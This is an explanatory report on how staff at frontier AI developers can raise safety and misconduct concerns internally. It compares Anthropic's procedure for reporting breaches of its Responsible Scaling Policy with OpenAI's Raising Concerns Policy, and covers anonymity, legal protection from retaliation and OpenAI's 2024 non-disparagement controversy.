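# How staff at frontier AI developers can raise concerns internally, and whether anonymous reports stay anonymous

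## What a concern-raising policy is and what it can promise

A concern-raising policy is a company's written rules on who may report what and to whom, how the company handles the report, and what protection the person reporting gets. Many employers call it a whistleblowing or "speak up" policy. At an ordinary company, staff use it to report problems such as fraud, harassment or misuse of funds. At a company that builds advanced AI, they may also want to report that a model is dangerous or that the company has skipped a test it had promised to run.

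Frontier AI developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes frontier models as the most capable "foundation models", which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. Outsiders know these models mainly through the limited information that developers choose to disclose. In a 2024 index of openness cited in the California report, 14 developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they did to reduce them.

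Staff see more of a developer's work than outsiders do. They may read test results months before a release, work with models that the company never releases, or know that a deadline cut an evaluation short. The same is true in older industries. The preamble to the European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), describes manufacturers and distributors as the primary source of evidence about unsafe products, which makes reports from their staff especially valuable. Staff who are close to the evidence can still be wrong. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022) notes that whistleblowers rarely know the full picture, and argues that employers should protect people who report in honest error.

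### The standards for judging a policy

Outside reviewers mostly judge a company's policy against the same few texts. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, assessed OpenAI's first published policy against two of them, the EU directive and Terracol's principles, which the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International published. The expert reviewers listed in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) include the scholar who convened the group behind another standard, ISO 37002.

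That standard, ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), offers voluntary guidelines for organisations of any size or sector. It asks them to build a system on trust, impartiality and protection, and to take each report through four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. Its broad definition of wrongdoing covers any act or omission that can cause harm, including future harm and risks to public health and safety. An engineer who thinks next month's release is unsafe could therefore report it as wrongdoing, even if no rule forbids the release.

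Terracol's 20 principles have a similar scope, covering conduct that is "unlawful, abusive or can cause harm", but are stricter about accountability. Under them, an employer should offer at least one channel for anonymous reports, review the system every year and publish figures on the number of reports and their outcomes. It should also tell staff which protections come from the law and which it offers voluntarily, a distinction that matters a good deal in the United States.

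The EU directive is law, but its scope is narrower. Member states must ensure that private employers with 50 or more workers set up an internal reporting channel. The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. The directive does not cover a concern that a model is dangerous if no EU rule is involved.

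### The life of a report

Suppose an engineer believes that colleagues released a model without finishing a required safety test. The first step is intake, usually through one of several channels. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let employees go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or a hotline. Terracol considers managers the most natural choice, but the employer should warn staff that a manager may be less impartial than a dedicated office, or less able to protect their identity. Whoever receives the report should then confirm receipt, which the European Union requires within seven days.

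The next step is triage, in which someone sorts the report by type and urgency, takes any immediate precautions and decides who should handle it. ISO suggests weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm. At an AI company, triage requires technical knowledge, because a person who normally handles harassment complaints may not recognise that a missing test result is serious. If the report belongs in another system, Terracol would have the employer direct the reporter there and transfer the report only with the reporter's consent.

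The person assigned to handle a report may have a conflict of interest. The directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Terracol adds that this person should have direct access to the board, and that the company needs a separate procedure for reports about the people who run the system. AIWI cites the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises insiders to be wary of channels that a legal department handles, because company lawyers must serve the company's interests and not the reporter's.

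The investigator then establishes the facts. In the engineer's case, this might mean comparing the test logs with the written requirement and interviewing the people who approved the release. ISO's definition of an investigation also covers whether wrongdoing "is likely to occur", which is much harder to establish than whether a test took place. People accused in the report also have rights, and Terracol asks employers to presume them innocent and let them respond.

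At the end of the inquiry, the company should find each allegation substantiated, unsubstantiated or inconclusive, and act on that finding. It might halt the release, discipline someone, repair the damage or notify a regulator. Terracol also recommends that employers fix weaknesses the inquiry exposes, even if nobody did anything wrong. For example, if the engineer's colleagues had honestly misread an ambiguous testing rule, the company should rewrite the rule.

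Companies can neglect feedback to the reporter more easily than any other part of the policy. Without it, a reporter cannot tell whether the company investigated carefully and found nothing or never read the report. The directive requires companies to tell the reporter, within three months of acknowledging the report, what they have done or plan to do and why. Terracol considers a single update too little and recommends updates at least every three months, a chance for the reporter to comment on the findings before they become final, and a way to appeal.

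### Anonymous and confidential reports

"Confidential" and "anonymous" describe different promises, though people often use the words interchangeably. The recipient of a confidential report knows who the reporter is and promises to limit who else finds out, while the recipient of an anonymous report never learns the reporter's name. ISO also recognises open reporting, where the reporter does not ask for secrecy.

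Confidentiality lets the investigator interview the reporter, judge how much they were in a position to know, and watch for retaliation, meaning any adverse treatment for raising a concern. But the reporter's protection depends on the recipient's discretion and on the law. Under the directive, the duty of confidentiality covers any detail from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity. Authorities and courts can still require disclosure in some proceedings, normally after warning the reporter.

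An anonymous reporter does not have to trust the recipient with their name, but the recipient may still be able to guess it, especially if the report describes a meeting of only four people. An employer also cannot protect someone it cannot identify, and a reporter who later loses their job may struggle to prove that the company knew who sent the report. The directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but it protects anonymous reporters who are later identified and suffer retaliation. Terracol wants every organisation to accept anonymous reports.

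Companies usually make anonymous reporting workable through a third-party hotline, which is a website or phone line run by an outside vendor. The reporter describes the problem there and typically receives a case number and a password. The vendor passes the report to designated people at the company, who post their questions on the vendor's site. The reporter can log back in to answer them and upload documents without giving a name. A first report often leaves out something the investigator needs, and the inquiry may stop there if the investigator has no way to ask for it.

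The vendor does not normally decide anything. Terracol would limit its role to receiving and acknowledging reports and relaying feedback, with investigations only case by case. The company remains responsible for following up, so a hotline can keep a reporter's name from the company, but the report itself goes to the same people as any other. How well the hotline protects the name depends partly on what the vendor records and what its contract allows it to share. Terracol asks employers to write guarantees of confidentiality into that contract.

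### Inside the company, to an authority, or to the public

Staff can raise a concern in three ways, which the directive calls internal reporting, external reporting to a competent authority, and public disclosure. In the United States, the authority might be the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, or a state attorney general. Public disclosure could mean a newspaper interview or a post on social media.

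Many whistleblowers report internally before going to a regulator. About 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had done so, according to *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), a briefing for the US Congress. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by AIWI, puts the share at three-quarters, citing the SEC's 2021 report. Both figures cover only people who eventually went to the regulator and received an award, so they leave out everyone whose employer fixed the problem and everyone who gave up.

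Under EU law, someone reporting a breach can go straight to an authority, but member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Before going public, the person must generally have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the deadline. Exceptions include an imminent danger to the public interest and a risk of irreversible damage. Staff at AI companies have pressed for clearer ways to raise concerns, most visibly in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

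### Why a policy is not a legal right

Most American private-sector employees work "at will", which means the employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids that reason. A policy that promises no retaliation might look like such a contract, and American courts have sometimes read binding promises into staff handbooks. Employers use disclaimers to guard against this. AIWI describes at-will disclaimers as standard across US technology companies, and concludes that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly grants one and the employment contract does not take it back. How a court would treat a particular AI company's policy is less certain, because that would depend on the policy's wording and the state, but an employee who reports a concern with only the policy for protection is relying largely on the company's good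 will.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues on corporate retaliation cases brought under US federal whistleblower statutes. In more than nine out of ten of those cases, the person had reported internally. This doesn't by itself show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the cases even if internal reports are no riskier.

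Statutes forbid some kinds of retaliation, but their main limitation for AI safety is that they tend to protect only reports of illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk to others, without breaking any existing law. They wrote before California passed its frontier AI law, which changed this for some developers and some employees.

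Even a report of illegal conduct may lack protection if it goes to the wrong recipient. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about possible violations of securities law, and the company fired him, according to *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. Somers had not gone to the SEC, but he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. He relied on another clause of the act, which bans retaliation for disclosures protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, including some internal reports.

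In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. The justices held that when a statute defines a term, courts must follow that definition. The reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still had a purpose, because the clause could help someone who reports to both the company and the SEC if the company punishes them for the internal report.

Purely internal reporters kept their rights under Sarbanes-Oxley, but Vanatko explains that these are worth less because the employee must go through an administrative process before suing, has less time to act and cannot recover double back pay. Senator Charles Grassley had warned the Court, in a brief that the National Whistleblower Center describes, that the narrow reading would "discourage internal reporting". The US Chamber of Commerce feared the opposite outcome, a wave of expensive lawsuits that bypassed companies' internal processes. Both statutes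 deal with fraud and securities law, so they would cover a safety researcher only if, for example, the company had misled investors about a model's risks.

European law is more favourable to reporters whose concerns it covers. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its action. No employment contract or company policy can waive these rights.

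### Safety frameworks

Much of what AI staff might report concerns rules that the companies wrote for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published commitments on dangerous capabilities. It typically lists those capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023 and now in a third version that took effect in February 2026. Staff can check the company's conduct against its framework. An engineer who sees that a required test was not done can file a noncompliance report, which is a report that a specific commitment, policy or law has been broken. A colleague who thinks the test itself is too weak to catch the danger has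 only a general safety concern, which a policy written around broken commitments may not cover.

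## Anthropic: reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a written procedure for staff who believe the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The procedure covers only breaches of the RSP, and other misconduct falls under separate policies. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP.

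### How the procedure became public

In its first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to set up a noncompliance reporting policy by the time it reached its next tier of safeguards. The policy would allow anonymous feedback, with a reporting chain that ended at the board. The company had a procedure running by the spring of 2024. In the second version of the RSP, that October, it promised a process for staff to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) of possible breaches.

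Outsiders learned of the procedure mostly from passing mentions. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish referred to an anonymous line for reporting RSP noncompliance in a forum post collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He was answering criticism of the company's non-disparagement agreements, which bar people who sign them from criticising the company.

When readers asked how the line worked, another Anthropic employee publicly described the steps they would take. They would first open an internal short link, whose name they had to look up because they had forgotten it. The link led to a two-page policy, which linked to an outside vendor's reporting site that anyone could open from a personal device or after leaving the company. They would file the report there and get a password for later messages, as on other third-party hotlines. The report would go to the Responsible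 Scaling Officer (RSO), then McCandlish. An employee who didn't trust the RSO could go to the board instead, where the person responsible was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

One reader wanted the option of reporting to a board member other than the Amodeis, in case the concern was about the chief executive. The employee agreed that reporting Dario to Daniela might feel uncomfortable, said they would probably email a different director, and offered to suggest adding the option. They also doubted they would use the anonymous line, since they would be happy to raise a concern in a company chat channel. The employee trusted management and had clicked through only as far as the empty text box, so their account is good evidence that the line existed but weak evidence of how Anthropic treated reports.

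The same employee defended keeping the document private, arguing that its text mattered much less than whether the company followed it, and that preparing internal documents for release took time and invited hostile misreadings. A critic replied that a company could describe a good system in public while running a weak one, and that details would help outsiders tell the difference. As a compromise, the critic suggested letting an outside auditor read the policy and publish an opinion of it.

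Anthropic published the policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the company as the second major AI developer to publish one, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The claim about pressure is a little generous, because AIWI had been campaigning publicly for publication since July, and Anthropic released the policy in the same month as the separate framework it uses to comply with California's frontier AI law. The Information has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. A company can consistently publish its own procedure and oppose a legal duty, but the difference matters to staff because they can enforce only the legal duty.

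Anthropic released a revised policy internally within months, in February 2026, and posted it publicly on 24 March. The company's log of RSP updates, which runs to late May, lists no later revision of the reporting policy. The RSP itself has changed four times since February, most recently in July.

### What changed between the two versions

Under the December text, reports went to the RSO, who by then was Jared Kaplan, another cofounder. Reports about the RSO's own behaviour went to the president instead.

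The February text lets the reporter name another senior leader as the recipient. Someone who thinks the RSO is too close to a decision can now report to someone else without making an accusation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to giving staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

The revision also created a route for informal questions about possible violations and aligned the procedure with version 3.0 of the RSP, which rewrote the commitments that staff can report the company for breaking.

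In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in place. In version 3, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It feared that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety targets that it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic would breach the policy by failing to discuss a missed goal in its next Risk Report, but not merely by missing the goal.

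Risk Reports are the other main addition. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose, the precautions in place and its reasons for going ahead. It must follow the precautions it describes, or track and report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later Risk Report. If an engineer notices in March that the company has stopped using a safeguard described in February's report, Anthropic might still be complying, as long as it is tracking the change and discloses it later, so the engineer may not know for months whether there is a violation to report.

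Some commitments in version 3 are firmer. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in building a highly capable model, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. When asked in 2026 for examples of serious violations, an Anthropic employee listed breaches of both rules. The employee also listed knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report, excessive redaction of the copies sent to outside reviewers, and retaliation against someone who had reported noncompliance.

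Most of these breaches are failures of procedure or honesty. An employee who believes Anthropic followed every step but still made a dangerous decision has no breach to report.

### Which rules the procedure covers

Anthropic now has two safety frameworks, and its reporting policy is written for only one of them, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is voluntary and focuses on chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic uses the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's law and other regulations. That framework also covers offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation.

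This division could confuse a reporter. A researcher who learns that colleagues skipped a required assessment of a model's hacking ability may have found a breach of the compliance framework but not of the RSP. The concern would then fall under Anthropic's separate Safety and Compliance policy. Outsiders could read the RSP procedure when AIWI wrote in December 2025, but the policies for other matters were not public, and AIWI found the relationship between them and the RSP procedure "a bit confusing". This matters because the unpublished policies covered many of the binding rules, and a breach of the compliance framework is more likely than a breach of the voluntary RSP to also break the law.

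It is also unclear exactly who may use the RSP procedure. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but AIWI thought the December text appeared to extend to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. Outside evaluators would be useful reporters because they may notice that a published account of a test differs from the test they ran. AIWI said it still had to clarify the position of partners and the wider contract workforce.

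Staff also need enough information to recognise a breach, and the RSP relies on them to do so in at least one case. Anthropic must send a Risk Report on a highly capable model to an outside reviewer if the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic notes that employees who see the full version can object if they think the cuts have gone that far. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted report. Version 3.4 guarantees it to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic gave the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth as its reasons. Those are reasonable grounds for restricting access, but the change leaves fewer people able to compare the full report with the public one.

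### Making a report

An employee who is unsure whether something breaks the RSP can start by asking about it informally, which the policy does not count as a report. This makes some sense, because many questions will turn out to be misunderstandings, and people may ask more readily if a question does not start an investigation. In 2024, the employee who described the hotline mentioned that colleagues were already doing something similar, occasionally posting "just wanted to check" messages in chat channels.

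Raising a concern informally has a drawback, because Anthropic's main obligations apply to reports. The company must investigate a report, document it and the findings, and include it in its updates to the board. If someone raises a serious problem informally and receives a reassuring answer, the problem may never be recorded in that system. An employee who finds the answer unconvincing still needs to file a report.

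Staff can make a formal report by email if they are willing to give their names, or through the hotline, which accepts anonymous reports. In December 2025, AIWI identified the hotline's vendor as NAVEX, which supplies reporting systems to employers. Anthropic assures staff that nobody can unmask an anonymous reporter. But the employee who described the hotline in 2024 acknowledged that if only one person could have known the facts in a report, the company could do little for that person beyond promising not to retaliate.

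The policy also tells reporters to leave out sensitive technical details. A report about a weak biological safeguard could itself explain how to defeat it, and an outside vendor's website is a poor place to keep such information. But the details may be what makes the report credible. It is easy to check the records for a skipped evaluation, but a claim that an evaluation was set up so that the model would fail may be hard to explain without describing the prompts, scoring and results. An investigator could ask for these later, but an anonymous reporter would then need a safe way to supply them without revealing who they are.

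Reporters must act in good faith, which ordinarily means honestly believing what they report. This condition need not penalise honest mistakes, which are likely at Anthropic because the RSP leaves much to judgement, including whether one model is "significantly more capable" than another. Two careful people could disagree about whether a decision complied.

### After the report arrives

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates the report. Its Integrity and Compliance team has a role in the process. The team's independence depends on whether it can open and finish an inquiry without the RSO's agreement, and on who receives its findings if the two disagree.

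The board receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not Anthropic substantiated them. It must also receive prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In those cases the company may also tell the public, but is not required to.

Including unsubstantiated reports in the quarterly updates to the board is one of the policy's better features. If the board saw only confirmed breaches, whoever ran the investigations could keep an awkward report from the directors by dismissing it. With the updates, directors can at least ask why the company rejected a claim. How useful the updates are depends on how much detail they contain, since directors would learn very little from a bare count. The RSP does not specify who writes the updates.

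Timing is a clearer weakness. Unlike European law, the policy sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or giving the reporter feedback. "Promptly" could mean a few days or several weeks. This matters because Anthropic releases models frequently, and a report filed before a release may concern a decision that the company cannot easily reverse afterwards. A quarterly update could reach the board well after customers have the model. The duty to give prompt notice does not prevent this delay, because it begins only once Anthropic has substantiated the report.

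### The RSO as investigator

Under the RSP, the RSO receives complaints and also proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The RSO and the chief executive give final approval to each Risk Report.

A researcher might believe that Anthropic knowingly understated in a Risk Report how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. By default, the complaint would go to the RSO, one of the two people who approved the report. If the dispute depended on an ambiguous sentence in the RSP, the RSO would also have authority to interpret it. Even an honest RSO could find it hard to see a flaw in their own judgement.

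There are practical arguments for the arrangement. The RSO knows the policy well, can understand a technical complaint and has the authority to fix a problem quickly. If a team is late with an evaluation, telling the RSO is probably the fastest way to get it done. The conflict becomes serious when the complaint is about an approval or an interpretation, which is also when it is most likely to involve a major release.

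Anthropic promises that at least one board member will receive any report about the RSO's conduct. The RSP does not specify whether disagreeing with a decision the RSO approved counts as a complaint about the RSO's conduct. If it does not, this safeguard would not cover many of the cases where it is needed.

The RSP also does not require that board member to be independent of management. In 2024 the designated director was the company's president, and under the December 2025 text the president still received complaints about the RSO. A board seat does not solve the problem identified by the reader who objected in 2024, because an executive director helps run the business whose conduct is in question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a more detached recipient. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on its Risk Reports, but the clause on noncompliance reporting gives the trust no role.

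Anthropic also commits to two checks that do not depend on the RSO's view of an individual complaint: regular internal reviews of how it implements the RSP, and a third-party review, commissioned roughly once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer with access to the files could establish whether the company investigated reports and passed them to the board. But the annual review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes, so it might confirm that an investigation took place without assessing whether the conclusion was right.

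### Retaliation and going outside the company

Anthropic prohibits retaliation against people who report, and the policy lists examples of what counts as retaliation. If a manager insists that a change in an employee's work was routine, the employee can point to this list, but it doesn't establish why the manager made the change.

The policy also calls internal reports of RSP noncompliance "protected activity". In American employment law, that phrase usually means conduct that a statute forbids employers to punish. AIWI read the passage as saying that the law protects these reports from retaliation. It noted that this claim could have various legal bases, and listed it among the points to clarify before publishing a full evaluation.

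The law may not protect someone who reports a breach of the RSP, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. Some reports would qualify anyway, for instance if the same facts also showed a breach of California's frontier AI law or a false statement to investors. For other reports, the phrase "protected activity" may be only a promise in a company policy, so an engineer who reports a breach of the RSP alone can't assume it gives them a claim in court.

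The policy recognises reports to outside authorities only for potential violations of law. This follows from the RSP being voluntary, since there is often no agency responsible for enforcing a company's commitments to itself. The employee who discussed the hotline in 2024 was asked about reporting to the government, and could not see why officials would get involved in a private organisation's voluntary commitments, but thought a commitment made to the White House or at an international summit might be different.

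Staff have somewhat more freedom to speak publicly. In 2024, McCandlish acknowledged that some earlier non-disparagement agreements had been unclear and promised that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. The RSP now commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising such concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must allow the person to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This commitment covers criticism but does not mention confidential information, so a former employee could say that Anthropic had broken the RSP and still face a dispute over publishing the documents that prove it.

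### What Anthropic has disclosed about breaches

According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some information about use of the reporting system, as part of a review of the RSP with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. AIWI wants the company to publish such information regularly, including the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. The RSP requires the company to give the board information about reports, but not to publish regular figures. In the December policy, Anthropic committed to checking compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed this commitment as a first among frontier developers, but noted that Anthropic had not explained what it would measure.

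Anthropic has been more specific about some of the breaches themselves. When it issued the second version of the RSP in October 2024, it described four ways it had fallen short of the first version during the policy's first year. It had completed its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

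Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It attributed the findings to its own review of the year and did not mention whether a staff report had led to any of them. The third lapse is the most instructive for staff who might report a concern. A test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe, and the people who ran the test are the most likely to notice. Anthropic's remedies included tracking such gaps systematically and extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so a delay like the one it had disclosed would no longer break the rule.

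## OpenAI: the Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI has one policy for almost everything its staff might want to report, from fraud to an unsafe model. It published a three-page version in October 2024, after a public row over contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company. A 13-page version replaced it on 12 January 2026. The new version has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, and OpenAI promises a formal investigation only for misconduct.

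### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that, by his account, the equity he gave up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

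Six days later the news site Vox published the terms. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Business Insider had reported a standard package of $300,000 in salary and around $500,000 a year in "profit participation units", OpenAI's form of equity.

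*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the agreements would have barred even criticism based on facts that were already public. The threat to equity appears to date from 2017, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Because people who signed could not mention the agreement, outsiders learned of it only when someone refused to sign.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the day after the Vox article. He confirmed that the clause existed but said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the clause and should have. Vox then published more documents. According to Business Insider, they included incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the terms and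 approved them. Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers but is weaker evidence that he knew how OpenAI used the terms when people left.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. According to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company acknowledged that they might have heard they had to sign to keep their equity. It told them it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused.

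Altman later repeated that OpenAI had never used its right to cancel equity. That may well be true, but a company rarely has to carry out a threat when almost nobody defies it. The reversal was also OpenAI's choice. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare as observing that the law still allowed any frontier developer to propose equally broad contracts.

### The complaint to the SEC

The agreements may also have been illegal. An SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC under this rule. A letter on their behalf, dated 1 July, asked the agency's chair to act quickly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate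 the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), their lawyer said the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act and possibly obstruction of justice laws.

Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), put the specific allegations to Altman in August. The complainants said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that staff had to waive the whistleblower rewards that Congress created, and that the agreements were confidential even though they contained unlawful terms. The consent requirement would have been especially damaging, because staff who asked for permission would have revealed that they were about to report the company.

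OpenAI denied trying to keep staff away from regulators. In July 2024 a spokesperson said the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The following month, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), another spokesperson said this included the right to go to any national, federal, state or local agency. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents.

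The complainants objected to contracts that employees had signed, while OpenAI pointed to a policy it had written. A company's policy can permit reports to regulators while its contracts appear to forbid them, and a cautious employee would probably follow the contract. Warren and Trahan asked Altman whether the employee handbook or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. Senator Grassley (2024) asked how many times since 2023 staff had asked OpenAI to let them disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each request. Such requests would be evidence that staff believed they needed permission.

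The complainants argued that changing the contracts was not enough. They cited KBR, an engineering company that the SEC sanctioned in 2015 over a restrictive confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording. The SEC has not disclosed any action against OpenAI, according to AIWI, so there is no public ruling on whether the agreements broke the law.

### The hotline and the first published policy

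OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, opened before the Vox article was published, so it was not a response to the scandal. OpenAI (2026) dates the opening to April 2024, although the company told senators that July that it had opened in March. When current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, calling for anonymous reporting processes among other things, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the Integrity Line in the company's defence.

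Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had resulted from them, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who made one. OpenAI publishes no such figures, according to AIWI's ratings of AI companies' transparency about their reporting systems.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and noted that it already had such a policy long before then. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the document was public relations, because the policy contained few specific guarantees and sent reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute.

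OpenAI prohibited retaliation even if a concern turned out to be unsubstantiated, and banned staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The policy was vaguer about what happened after a report was made. People who gave their names "may be provided with feedback", case by case. The policy set no deadlines, and OpenAI asked people raising concerns not to investigate for themselves.

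The 2024 policy was weakest on safety. It covered AI safety concerns where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI classed research plans, product launches and strategy as "business or policy decisions" and referred concerns about them to the teams responsible. An engineer's concern that a launch was dangerous might therefore go back to the people planning it.

### Who and what the 2026 policy covers

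The January 2026 policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Contract staff must first report to their own employer if the matter is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI employees. This could delay a warning if, for example, a contractor testing a model finds that it gives a dangerous answer and does not treat the matter as an emergency.

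OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. This is much broader than the 2024 wording because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. The examples include weak safeguards against a known misuse, gaps in testing before a launch, and risks from new capabilities.

The policy defines misconduct as violating a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. Breaking a law on safe AI development counts as misconduct, but the policy lists violations of OpenAI's own AI policies only when they are intentional. The equivalent item in the 2024 version covered any violation.

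This affects reports about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The 2026 policy gives noncompliance with the framework as its first example of an AI safety concern, so a report that a team skipped a required test by mistake would probably go through the safety procedure. If the team skipped the test deliberately, the report could be about misconduct. The person reporting may know that the test is missing but be unable to find out why, and the policy does not specify who decides whether the report concerns safety or misconduct. OpenAI does tell staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure that it qualifies.

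The list of misconduct also includes things a whistleblower might do, such as leaking to the media, mishandling restricted data, setting up unauthorised communication channels and, unless the law protects it, taking documents out of OpenAI's IT system. A company has good reason to stop staff from taking its model designs, but an engineer who saves test results as evidence could face a misconduct inquiry while believing they are preparing a report. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI gave mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing three employees in autumn 2026. The employees dispute this.

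### How OpenAI handles a misconduct report

Staff can take a concern about misconduct to a manager, the Compliance team, human resources, the legal team, security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the concern within two business days, well within the European Union's limit.

OpenAI then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. If the report credibly alleges that someone broke a law or a policy, an investigation team takes the lead, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers who work with Security. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. It warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague, which is a particular risk for people who leave out details to protect their identity.

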